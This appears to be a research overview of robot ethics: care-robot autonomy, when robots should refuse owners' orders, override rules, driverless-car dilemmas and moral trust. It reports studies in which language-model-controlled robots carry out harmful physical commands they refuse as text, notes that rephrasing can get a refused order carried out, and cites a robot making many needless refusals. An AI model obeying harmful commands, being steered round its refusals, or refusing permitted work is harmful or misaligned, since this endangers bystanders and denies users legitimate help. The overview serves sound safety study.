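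Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, monitoring, and companionship*, report that professional carers usually thought Louis should decide about his poker as long as he had mental capacity. Some carers suspected that his children wanted to protect their inheritance, but older people defended the children. One pointed out that they would have to "pick up the pieces" if he ran into debt, and another thought that losing the house would make it a family problem.

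His falls affect other people too. After one fall, he lay on the floor for so long that he developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns staying with him. Participants of all three kinds thought the robot's settings could take account of such burdens. A professional carer said his children could not force him to accept the alerts, but could tell him that otherwise they would be unable to look after him.

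The focus groups were more willing to compromise on a person's wishes than participants in the experiments were. They considered people whose choices created work and worry for others, whereas the patient in the Finnish story and Mrs M. had no relatives, so their refusals burdened nobody else.

The groups have their own limits. Most participants came from the project's standing panels, and some had already helped with earlier stages of its work. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke conflicts between values and did not count how many people held each opinion. Neither the discussions nor Sorell and Draper's framework covers people with dementia in much depth.

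### When a robot should stop reminding and call the doctor

Draper and colleagues found that the older people wanted the robot to call for help in an emergency but did not agree on how serious the risk had to be. A robot needs some threshold, and one way to set it is to assign numbers to the conflicting duties. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson did this with a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Soares and colleagues name Anderson and colleagues among the few researchers who have discussed such dilemmas for healthcare robots.

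The Andersons' robot weighs the duties to benefit the patient, prevent harm and respect autonomy. It scores each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient would lose, and how soon each would happen. The scores change the longer the patient goes without taking the medicine. At some point reminding him becomes better than leaving him alone, and if he keeps refusing, telling the doctor may become better than staying silent.

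In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reminder takes away 1 point of autonomy and a call to the doctor takes away 2, because the call is more intrusive and tells someone else about the refusal. The loss from a missed dose, whether harm or lost benefit, grows steadily to a maximum. The robot takes each step once that loss is as large as the step's reduction in autonomy.

| Medicine | Maximum loss | Hours until maximum | Robot reminds the patient | Robot calls the doctor |
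|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart medicine | 2 | 4 | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
| Antibiotic | 2 | 12 | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
| Sedative | 1 | 4 | After 4 hours | Never |

For the heart medicine, the loss grows by 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 points an hour. It reaches 1 after two hours, when the robot reminds the patient, and 2 after four hours, when the robot stops reminding him and calls the doctor. The sedative's loss never rises above 1, so if the father refuses it, the robot reminds him once and then leaves him alone. A real robot would remind people before the harm had built up, which the doctor could arrange by entering shorter times.

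This robot would avoid much of what people objected to in the experiments and focus groups. It never uses force, accepts a patient's refusal of something unimportant, and brings in a doctor to talk to the patient when a refusal is dangerous. The doctor would also give patients someone they could question, which many of the care-home residents wanted.

The result depends heavily on who supplies the numbers. In the Finnish story, the chief physician insists on a medicine that is not classed as essential in the robot's database. If the physician enters a maximum loss of 2, the robot will eventually report the patient's refusal to the same physician who gave the order. If the number comes from the database, it may be 1, which would make the patient's refusal final. The robot does the same arithmetic in both cases, so the conflict between doctor and patient becomes a conflict over which number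 to use.

A fixed penalty for overriding autonomy is also too simple for the people in the focus groups. Louis would probably set a much higher penalty for a call about his falls than Marie would for a reminder to take her antibiotics, since she likes the reminders. The robot could let each user set the penalty, within limits, but then someone would have to decide whether Louis may set it so high that the robot never calls.

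The three duties concern only the patient, so the calculation gives no weight to his daughters-in-law or the days they spent looking after him. A fourth duty, to the family, would give their burden some weight, but it would also give weight to children mainly worried about their inheritance, and the robot has no obvious way to tell the two apart.

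## When people want a robot to refuse its owner to protect others

The reminder robot weighs only its duties to its patient, not any duty to the neighbour, who never agreed to have a robot near him. If the daughter tells the care robot to push him off her father's doorstep, his safety depends on whether it refuses. Refusing here means deliberately not carrying out a command, rather than failing to because of a fault such as a flat battery. People seem to want robots to refuse dangerous orders, but researchers have rarely tested orders that would benefit the owner and harm someone else.

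### Dangerous orders

For *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) wrote ten stories in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order in a setting such as a hospital, warehouse or office. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses concern that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers a safer way to do the job. The 54 participants read all ten stories, each with one of the three responses picked at random, and rated the robot on trust, safety, blame and other measures.

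On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. These differences of more than three points are much larger than those between humans and robots in the rescue and care experiments, most of which were below one point. People rated the robot that offered an alternative as the safest and the one that expressed concern as the most empathetic.

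It is less clear whom they wanted the robot to protect. In the only story Kuzmenko and Shvai print, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity, and the worried robot replies that this "could harm me or others". The crate could fall on a passer-by, the supervisor or the robot. A supervisor who gives that order has probably misjudged the load and would be glad to be corrected. The daughter who wants her neighbour pushed has made no such mistake, and a refusal would frustrate her.

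The participants were also young (22 on average), most lived in Ukraine, and 41% already had some exposure to robotics. They read only about clearly risky orders and considerate refusals, so their answers can't show how people react to a blunt refusal or to a robot that refuses a harmless order.

Kuzmenko and Shvai studied needless refusals in a simulation. A robot that always obeyed caused harm on about 70% of risky commands. One that refused whenever its estimate of the risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on about 26%, and one that learned by trial and error caused harm on 0.5%. But the learning robot refused almost twice as often as the threshold robot, and 78% of its refusals were justified, compared with 91% of the threshold robot's, so its owner would have to put up with many more needless refusals.

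In part of the simulation, the threshold also depends on the person giving the orders:

threshold = base level + *a* × (1 − trust) + *b* × (1 − mood)

Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood makes the robot more likely to refuse. But their formula appears to raise the level of risk above which the robot refuses, which would make it refuse less often. In either case, it is strange for a decision about the neighbour's safety to depend on the daughter's mood.

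People may be less keen on refusals when nobody is in danger. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on when a robot should act, ask or refuse, cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. It cites the study when discussing instructions that a robot cannot carry out. A failed attempt may do little harm in those cases, but a failed attempt to move a man gently off a doorstep could break his hip.

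### Taking the patient's side against strangers

A robot can also harm third parties without any order, by favouring the person it serves. Wasielewska asked 40 students aged 17 to 24, mainly of languages and social science, about the care robot that used force on boys trying to steal an old man's medicine. Most approved, and their average was about 4.85 on a six-point scale where 6 is strong agreement that the robot acted rightly. A human carer who did the same got 5.02. The robot's figure is converted from a reported average of 1.15 out of 5. Wasielewska scored this story in reverse, so that a high score meant support for Asimov's rule against injuring people.

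Most students explained that the robot was defending itself and the man in its care. That is a reason to allow force against attackers, but not against a visiting neighbour. The students might have answered very differently if the old man had sent the robot to take medicine from the boys. Everyone read the robot stories before the human ones, and Wasielewska suspects that this order hid some differences between the two.

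Another of her stories does include an order. The head of a hospital tells a robot surgeon to stop in the middle of a heart operation so that a young human surgeon can take over. The robot knows that it could finish faster and better, but it obeys. The students mostly approved, with an average of 3.55 out of 5 (not reversed this time), and many said that a robot should follow its supervisor's orders. Some added that they had assumed the patient's life was not at risk and that this mattered to their answer, so the students' support for obedience seems to have depended partly on nobody else being harmed.

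People do not necessarily predict that a robot will be fair to outsiders, though. For *Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users*, Reig, Carter and colleagues (2021) ran 48 sessions in which a participant played a spy searching an office for clues to a password. An assistant that belonged to someone else gave either helpful or misleading hints. A hidden person controlled the assistant, which was a robot, a figure on a screen or only a voice. Participants could interpret misleading hints as loyalty to the assistant's owner, whatever form the assistant took. However, they lost only time in a game. People can also recognise loyalty without approving of it, so the neighbour could see the robot's shove as loyal and still think it outrageous.

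Some people want robots to have a safeguard against their owners. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots across different application domains*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) surveyed 271 people in Sweden, 84 of whom added relevant comments. One wrote that a robot needs enough moral sense to stop anyone who tries to use it to hurt other people, but asked how anyone would decide what was right. Sixteen of the comments raised moral concerns. One person objected that a robot's morality would depend on what its programmer considered moral, and another said that anything that cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions.

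### Cars that would sacrifice their owners

In the neighbour's case the owner loses little, since the daughter only has to put up with his visits. Research on driverless cars tests a much harsher demand, that a machine should let its owner die to save other people. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online studies in the United States. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

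Participants also rated how carmakers *should* program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. They predicted that carmakers *would* favour the passenger more than that, with a median of 70. Approval also depended on how many people would be saved. In the second study (451 participants), only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

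People tended to approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but they were less willing to buy one. In the third study, people imagined riding with a relative or other companion, then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that would minimise deaths and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if it killed ten or twenty pedestrians. Even people who imagined a relative in the car tended to rate sacrificing the passengers as moral. In the fourth study, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car to buy.

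Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that each person does better by choosing selfishly, but everyone does worse if everyone chooses that way. For example, suppose eleven people each buy a car. In a crash, one of them, picked at random, is riding in their own car and the other ten are on the road in front of it. The car must kill either its passenger or all ten pedestrians. The table gives the chance of dying for one of the eleven, who is deciding which kind of car to buy.

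| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 in 11 | 11 in 11 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 10 in 11 |

Her own car matters only in the one case out of eleven in which she is the passenger, and then a protective car saves her. So she is safer with a protective car, whatever the others buy. The same is true of each of them, but if they all buy protective cars, everyone's chance of dying rises from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11.

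The usual remedy is a law that makes everyone choose the better option. In the fifth study, people on average opposed a law requiring such sacrifices, though less strongly for cars than for human drivers. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one required by the government to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could lead to more deaths overall if it put people off cars that crash less often. They collected these answers in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and they did not expect the attitudes to be permanent.

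The rescue experiments never put the robot's owner in danger, but these surveys hint at what would happen if they did. People might praise a fisherman's robot that left its owner in the water to save two strangers, and still decline to buy one. A care robot that refuses to push visitors should be easier to sell, because its owner gives up very little. The daughter might still prefer a robot that obeys her, while hoping that her neighbours' robots would refuse to push people.

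### Five tests for accepting an order

If people want robots to refuse some orders, designers need a way for a robot to tell which ones. The roboticists Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, proposed five tests that an order must pass before a robot accepts it. Applied to the daughter's order, they are:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to push someone off a doorstep?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to, or is its arm broken?
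3. Priority and timing: can it do so now, or has the father just fallen in the bathroom?
4. Social role: does its relationship to the daughter oblige it to do what she wants?
5. Permissibility: would pushing the neighbour violate any moral or other norm?

A robot that stops at either of the first two tests is unable to obey, so only the later tests lead to refusals in the strict sense. Briggs and Scheutz concentrate on the last two. For the fourth test, they describe two roles, supervisor and administrator. The robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except on matters reserved for an administrator. If the daughter is the administrator, her father is a supervisor, and the list of permitted visitors is a reserved matter, the robot is obliged to follow her order about the neighbour but not her father's wish to let him in. The neighbour has neither role, so the robot isn't obliged to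 open the door when he asks.

Under the fifth test, the robot takes on a task only if it is obliged to do it *and* nothing permits it to leave the task undone. One rule permits any agent to leave an unsafe task undone, and another defines a task as unsafe if it could harm any agent. Pushing the neighbour could harm him, so the robot is permitted not to do it and does not adopt the order as a goal. His lack of a role makes no difference, because the rule covers everyone.

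The definition of "unsafe" is very broad, since even carrying a hot cup of tea past the neighbour could harm him. In practice it may be too narrow, because the robot recognises only the dangers that programmers have described to it. If nobody has written a rule that an old man may fall when pushed, an order to push him passes the tests. The tests also apply only to orders. They can stop the robot from pushing the neighbour, but if the daughter pushes him herself, they give the robot no reason to help him up.

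Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system with a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it started to, detected with its sonar that there was no support ahead, and said it could not go on. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked forward.

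That promise was a reasonable exception to the rule about harm, because the person making it was in a position to prevent the fall. The robot should not make a similar exception if the daughter says that the neighbour will be fine, because the hip at risk is his and he has not said that he trusts her. The published demonstrations covered dangers to the robot, obstacles in its way and orders from people without authority. None involved a bystander, and the programmers had written the robot's explanations by hand for particular cases.

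How a robot words its refusal also matters. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) treat wording as a separate problem from deciding when to refuse. Consistent with that, considerate refusals in Kuzmenko and Shvai's stories received high ratings.

### When the owner may insist

The daughter may not accept the robot's answer. An override lets a person make the robot act after it has refused. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) set out when a user should have this power. They want the robot to give its reasons, and the user to show that she has the authority to insist and accepts liability for the result. The reasons and verdicts below are theirs, with examples adapted to the father's home.

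| Why the robot refuses | Example | Can the user override? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | There is no food for the sandwich | No |
| Danger to the user | The father wants help onto a wobbly stool | Yes |
| Danger to the environment, including other people | The daughter wants the neighbour pushed | No |
| Danger to the robot | The robot would have to go out in a storm | In an emergency |
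| The task is unethical | The daughter wants the robot to spread a lie about the neighbour | Yes |
| The task is antisocial | The father wants loud music at midnight | Yes |
| The task is illegal | The daughter wants the neighbour's post opened | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | The robot would have to interrupt the laundry | In an emergency |

The "user" in the second row is the person who gives the order. The father could therefore insist on a risky dose of the sedative if he asked for it himself. His daughter can't override the robot's refusal to give it to him, even though she owns the robot, because her order would endanger someone else.

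Slavkovik and colleagues are not entirely consistent about danger to the user. In one of their examples, a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to cross the road while a driver is running a red light. They say the owner should not be able to override the robot, although the table would allow it. The difference is probably that the owner doesn't know about the car, and people can accept a risk only if they know about it.

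The verdict on danger to the robot seems to fit public opinion. In a third story by Wasielewska, a military robot abandons a mission to avoid damage and capture. Students judged this less favourably than the same decision by a human soldier (3.18 against 3.83 out of 5). This was the only story in which ratings of the robot and the human differed significantly.

An operator can accept a risk to herself, but the people working near her machine should be protected because they have not agreed to the risk and cannot stop it. Slavkovik and colleagues give a different reason for allowing unethical and illegal acts. Like Bryson, they regard machines primarily as tools that extend a person's will, so they think a person who knows she is breaking a rule and accepts liability should be able to use the machine to break it.

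These two reasons conflict when an order wrongs a third party without putting them in physical danger. Another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples is an assistant that refuses on moral grounds to send phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. The table's rules would let the user override the refusal by accepting liability. But the recipients, like the workers beside the machine, have not consented. If lack of consent is a good reason to block the override for the workers, it seems to be a good reason to block it for the victims of fraud too.

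Whether a harm is physical is a poor guide to whether money can put it right. This weakens one possible defence, that liability can repair a financial loss but not a death. The daughter can pay for the neighbour's parcel if the robot takes it on her orders, but many phishing victims never find out whom to sue, because the senders hide. A payment also won't make the rest of the building think well of the neighbour again after the lie about him. Some physical harms, on the other hand, are minor and heal within a day.

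The two rules would fit together better if the robot first checked whether the order would seriously harm someone who had not agreed to it. If so, the user could not override the refusal, whether the harm was to the person's body, savings or reputation. If not, she could insist and take responsibility. This would still allow another of Slavkovik and colleagues' cases, in which a passenger makes a robot taxi perform an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital, if the road is clear. However, the robot would have to judge how serious a harm is, and people disagree about that. For example, it would have to decide whether loud music at midnight, which harms the neighbour a little every time, counts as serious harm.

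A complete ban on overrides when bystanders are in danger could also protect an attacker. If the neighbour were beating her father, the daughter would want the robot to pull the neighbour off, and Wasielewska's students would probably agree with her. But the robot might refuse because the neighbour could get hurt, and nobody could overrule it. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a robot should weigh different dangers according to the situation, which could lead it to accept the order in the first place, but this depends heavily on the robot understanding who started the fight.

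### A bag that may contain cigarettes

Entrants in a 2023 robotics competition had to propose ways to handle ethical conflicts in a care home. In their entry, *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) describe Mohammed, a resident who has breathing problems and depression and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes.

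Their solution borrows the idea of intelligent disobedience from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command that would lead their handler into danger. It has five steps:

1. The robot has fixed aims, such as keeping people healthy and safe.
2. It works out what Mohammed wants at the moment, which is to relax.
3. It works out how he plans to get it. It offers chewing gum, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
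4. It checks the plan against its fixed aims and finds a conflict.
5. It looks for a way out, for example by explaining that it cannot bring the bag and suggesting meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The final step resembles the refusals that Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants trusted most. The third step is the weakest. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment, and his insistence on having his own bag does not prove that he wants to smoke. They also acknowledge assuming that he shares the robot's concern for his health, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his.

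A ban on smoking indoors protects Mohammed from himself, but it also protects the other residents, some of whom may have bad lungs too. A robot concerned only with the other residents could bring the bag, remind him of the rule and object if he lit a cigarette inside. It would respect his control over his own belongings and intervene only when somebody else was about to breathe the smoke. Paster and colleagues propose that the robot refuse much earlier, which is harder to justify to Mohammed.

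They do mention requests that affect others more directly, such as a demand for another resident's medical records. But they say that their method gives no explicit guidance when several users have conflicting aims, and that it leaves designers to decide which ethical considerations count. In the father's home, designers would therefore have to decide in the first step whether the neighbour's safety is among the robot's fixed aims. If the only aims are the father's health and the daughter's peace of mind, the robot could go through all five steps and still push the neighbour. The entry is a proposal, and they suggest testing it in a simulation and a video game before using it on a robot.

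### Robots run by language models

Engineers increasingly use language models to control robots. These models contain broad knowledge of what hurts people, so nobody has to write a separate rule about pushing old men. That removes one weakness of Briggs and Scheutz's system. But tests in 2025 and 2026 of whether the models use this knowledge when they control a robot had mostly discouraging results.

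In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to judge whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. Every chatbot accepted at least one harmful task, and the worst accepted ten. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. The chatbots also accepted descriptions of some harmful acts that they rejected when the acts were named. This matters because an owner who wants a robot to do something harmful is unlikely to call it by its name. The researchers ran each test once, and those chatbots are now several generations old.

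Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built it partly from images of homes and offices and partly from hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people's judgments 83.6% of the time. The researchers also gave the model "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that it had to apply. It agreed with people 85.1% of the time when its constitution was Asimov's three laws.

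Rules helped much more when the researchers simulated a corrupted model by telling it to treat good as bad and bad as good. Agreement fell to 33.6% without rules, 65.1% with Asimov's laws and 80.9% with a very long list of generated rules. The model without rules had to answer a vaguer question, which somewhat exaggerates the difference. Rules can also cause errors. In one live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules was to be careful with fragile things.

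*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a later version of the benchmark that adds the limits of a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms. The supervisor's crate exceeds this kind of limit. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every leading model of 2025 broke at least 30% of such constraints when it also had to reason about physics and images. *ARC* adds that a good score would not settle what a particular robot has permission to do in a particular place. The father's robot, for example, could score well without knowing whether the neighbour is welcome.

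A model that recognises a harmful order may still carry it out. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the same harmful instructions as text and as commands to a robot with two arms. The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only 18% to 25% of the commands when they controlled the robot in simulation. On a physical robot, six models that directed the position of its hands refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that controlled its joints refused in 41% of 252. One model that refused every text request refused none on the physical robot.

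The records of the models' reasoning show that they sometimes missed the danger, sometimes named it without working out what would follow, and sometimes recognised the harm and went ahead. Many refusals came from doubt about what an object was, so the models might have obeyed more often with a clearer camera. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports slightly better results for newer models. Four of the six it tested refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

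Most of these tests use orders that are harmful as worded. So does the largest group of earlier benchmarks, according to *SayDo* (2026), which follows models from chat to robot control. At the father's door, the danger could come from the scene. "Close the door" is a harmless order unless the neighbour's hand is on the frame, and a robot that judged only the words would have no reason to hesitate. *CATWAY* reports that rewording a request can change how often a model acts on it by tens of percentage points, so an owner whose order is refused may only have to rephrase it.

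Manufacturers can add safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgment. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that checks each command before it reaches the robot's body. In a test with seven dangerous driving situations, the best versions of this check caught every bad command. A manufacturer could also limit the force of the robot's arms, which would protect the neighbour from a hard shove even if the model obeyed the daughter, but would not stop the robot from carrying off his parcel.

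## What moral expectations have to do with trusting a robot

If the neighbour knows that the care robot's arms can't push hard, he can rely on it not to break his hip, as long as the motors work as specified. To trust it with a parcel, he has to believe that it will hand the parcel over even if the daughter would rather it didn't. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can sensibly have that sort of confidence in a machine, and psychologists have tried to measure whether people do.

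### Reliance and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Someone who trusts another person counts on that person's goodwill, and can therefore feel betrayed. Reliance requires only a predictive expectation about what someone will do, while trust in Baier's sense adds a normative expectation about what they ought to do.

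On one account, people can rely on robots but cannot trust them. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that a machine has no emotions and cannot be held responsible, so it lacks what trust in Baier's sense requires. Bryson's comparison of robots to cars leads to the same conclusion. When a car's brakes fail, the driver may well feel betrayed by the garage or the manufacturer, but not by the car. On this account, if the daughter says she trusts her care robot, she can only mean that it works or that she trusts the company that made it.

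In *Can we trust robots?*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2012) argues that this leaves too much out. In his view, robots are neither humans nor mere tools, and trust grows out of social relations people are already in, usually without their first checking whether the thing they trust has intentions. A robot that talks and shares a home can enter those relations because of how it appears to the people there. After a year of friendly morning greetings, the father would probably feel betrayed if he found that the robot had put a sedative in his soup, even if a philosopher told him that it had no goodwill.

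A defender of the reliance account can accept that he would feel this way and say that he should be angry at his daughter, who gave the order. That seems right in the soup case. It is harder to say who the anger should be directed at when a robot passes someone's room in a fire because it is following a general rule that its designers chose in good faith. Nobody showed that person ill will, but the family may still feel that something more than a malfunction happened.

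There is little direct evidence about such feelings. Most experiments ask people to rate a robot's qualities instead. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024) compared people's emotional responses to a robot and a human who had violated their trust, and wrote that little was known about the subject.

### Earning trust by keeping social norms

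In *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good intentions or behaviour from someone else. His account does not depend on what robots feel. His argument is roughly that societies prosper through cooperation, but anyone who cooperates gives others a chance to exploit them. Because of social norms, such as keeping promises and leaving other people's property alone, people know which of these chances others will pass up. A robot that maximised a narrow payoff would take such chances whenever it gained from them, and people would stop cooperating with it. Robots therefore have to earn trust by keeping the norms, mostly in ordinary situations where little is at stake.

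The parcels show how this works. Suppose the neighbour saves £1 worth of trouble each time the robot takes in a parcel for him, and loses £50 if it keeps one. If *p* is the chance that it keeps a parcel, the arrangement is worth his while only if:

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 50

So *p* must be below 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the robot obeys every order, *p* depends on how likely the daughter is to tell it to keep a parcel, and the neighbour hardly knows her. If the robot refuses to steal, *p* is only the chance that this refusal fails. The daughter may have no intention of stealing, but the neighbour can't be sure of that, so an obedient robot could still be useless for parcels. She loses too, because he is less likely to do favours for a household he is wary of.

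Kuipers's account fits the care robot better than the fire robot. The neighbour can watch the care robot for months before he leaves anything valuable with it. Most people in a burning building will meet the fire robot only once, so they have to judge it by the fire service's reputation.

Kuipers also makes the philosophical dispute less urgent. If the neighbour can count on the robot to leave the parcels alone, he has most of what he needs, even if Baier would call this reliance rather than trust. He still lacks someone to hold to account when the robot fails.

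A 2025 proposal about care supplies that person by treating trust as trust in a team of humans and robots, rather than in the robot alone. This fits the Finnish care-home residents who wanted someone to be able to check an order with the doctor. It also explains how the father could be betrayed even if a robot cannot betray anyone, since his daughter and his nurse are on the team and could betray him. But if the daughter wants him sedated and the nurse does not, telling him to trust the team doesn't help until he knows whose instructions the robot will follow. The proposal also doesn't cover the neighbour, who is not on the team.

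### Who can trust which robot

An owner can trust an obedient robot to do what she says. Other people can't sensibly trust it more than they trust her, because all they know is that it will obey her. If the father trusts his daughter completely, her robot's obedience won't worry him until she orders the sedative. The neighbour she wants off the doorstep doesn't have that confidence in her. A built-in limit on what the robot will do gives him some confidence in the robot, but only about the acts the limit covers.

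If a robot protects everyone equally, the neighbour can visit without worrying about what the daughter has told it. But the daughter can't count on it when she most wants its help. If she bought it believing it would take her side, its refusal breaks a normative expectation, and she may feel betrayed by a machine that has treated everyone else well. She would have a better case against the seller if the advertisement promised loyalty than if it explained the robot's limits.

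Making a robot loyal to the care recipient shifts the problem of trust to other people. The father can trust it to respect his refusal of the sedative, but without a built-in limit on that loyalty, the neighbour can't trust it to keep the father's newspapers out of the stairwell.

In the fire case, an obedient robot is less of a threat to other people, because its owner is a fire service with a duty to everyone in the building. Residents can trust the robot about as much as they trust the people who set its priorities. But they would have trouble checking which rules it follows, because robots with different rules can choose the same room.

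The conflict becomes much sharper if the resident in Room A of the earlier two-room example owns the robot. A robot that maximises expected survivors would leave him there and go to Room B. He may have approved of that rule in principle, as people in the driverless-car surveys tended to, but he presumably didn't buy a rescue robot expecting it to leave him behind.

### A questionnaire with two kinds of trust

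To find out whether people have moral expectations of robots, researchers need to separate those expectations from expectations about performance. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire for this, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) describes it as having 16 items, each rated from 0 to 7. The items measure how reliable, capable, ethical and sincere a robot or person seems, with four items for each quality. The average of the reliable and capable scores is *capacity trust*, and the average of the ethical and sincere scores is *moral trust*.

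A care robot that gives the father the right pill on time but against his will could therefore score high on capacity and low on morality, while a well-meaning robot that keeps dropping the pills could do the reverse.

Starr and colleagues used the questionnaire with a new version of the mine dilemma, in which the repairman at the switch asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, for advice. The assistant recommends either switching the train or not switching it, and the story ends before the repairman decides. Earlier experiments suggested that people blame humans less for leaving the switch alone, so the researchers wanted to know whether people would prefer a robot to recommend what they expect of robots or what they expect of the human it is advising.

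The researchers recruited 555 people. They excluded the 38.9% of those who read about a robot who rejected the idea of blaming one. They also excluded another 18% of the whole sample, who thought giving advice was not blameworthy or split the blame between the assistant and the repairman. That left between 71 and 77 people for each version.

Advisers who recommended switching the train got an average moral trust score of 4.41, compared with 3.80 for those who recommended leaving it alone. Human advisers scored 4.55 and robots 3.66. The evidence for both differences was very strong, and there was no sign that giving the more popular advice narrowed the gap between robots and humans. Capacity trust followed a different pattern:

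| Advice | Capacity trust in the human | Capacity trust in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the train and save the four | 4.66 | 5.15 |
| Leave the train alone | 4.19 | 3.86 |

People considered the robot that recommended saving the four the most reliable and capable adviser. The difference between the robot and the human was less certain when they advised leaving the train alone. Overall, people gave robots and humans similar scores for capacity but trusted robots less on the moral items, which suggests that trusting a robot involves more than believing it works.

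The blame ratings followed the pattern from the mine experiments. On a scale from 0 to 10, the robot got 5.26 for advising the repairman to leave the train alone and the human got 3.39. For advising him to switch it, the robot got 4.16 and the human 3.30, an inconclusive difference. Starr and colleagues were surprised that people trusted a human less for advising against the switch, since people have sometimes been lenient with a human who can't bring himself to sacrifice one miner. The researchers suggest that people sympathise less with an adviser than with the person who has to turn the switch.

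These results have some of the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. Both advisers answered the question, so people weren't marking either down for doing nothing, but the advice to save more lives was also the advice to act. Someone who gives a robot 3 out of 7 for sincerity may only be filling in the form. The people who objected most clearly to treating a robot as a moral agent, more than a third of the robot group, aren't included in these averages, and they may be the ones who agree with Ryan.

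### Errors and choices

If people have moral expectations of robots, a robot that wrongs them should lose trust in a different way from one that makes a mistake. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) proposes a search game to test this, in which a robot's moral violation and its performance failure would carry the same points penalty. In 2024, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues reported that in an online game with 100 participants, the moral violation damaged trust more than a performance failure with the same penalty.

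Other evidence is mixed. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot deliberately broke people's trust. Moral trust fell (*p* = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). But technical problems left only 14 usable participants, too few to show that performance trust was unaffected. Contrary to the 2024 result, a report from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL (2021), found that failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of benevolence or integrity.

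*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) may help explain the disagreement, because it measured trust before and after people learned why they had come to harm. In a computer simulation, 44 students, mostly Dutch, scouted for enemy troops in an area with hidden explosives. A partner who could detect explosives led the way. This was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. After a safe start, a bomb went off a few metres ahead, and the partner explained why. In one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had known the quickest route was dangerous but had chosen it because they were losing time.

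The students rated the partner three times in each mission, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Benevolence* here means acting in the student's interests, and *integrity* means keeping to acceptable principles.

| Explanation | Quality | After the safe start | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
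| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

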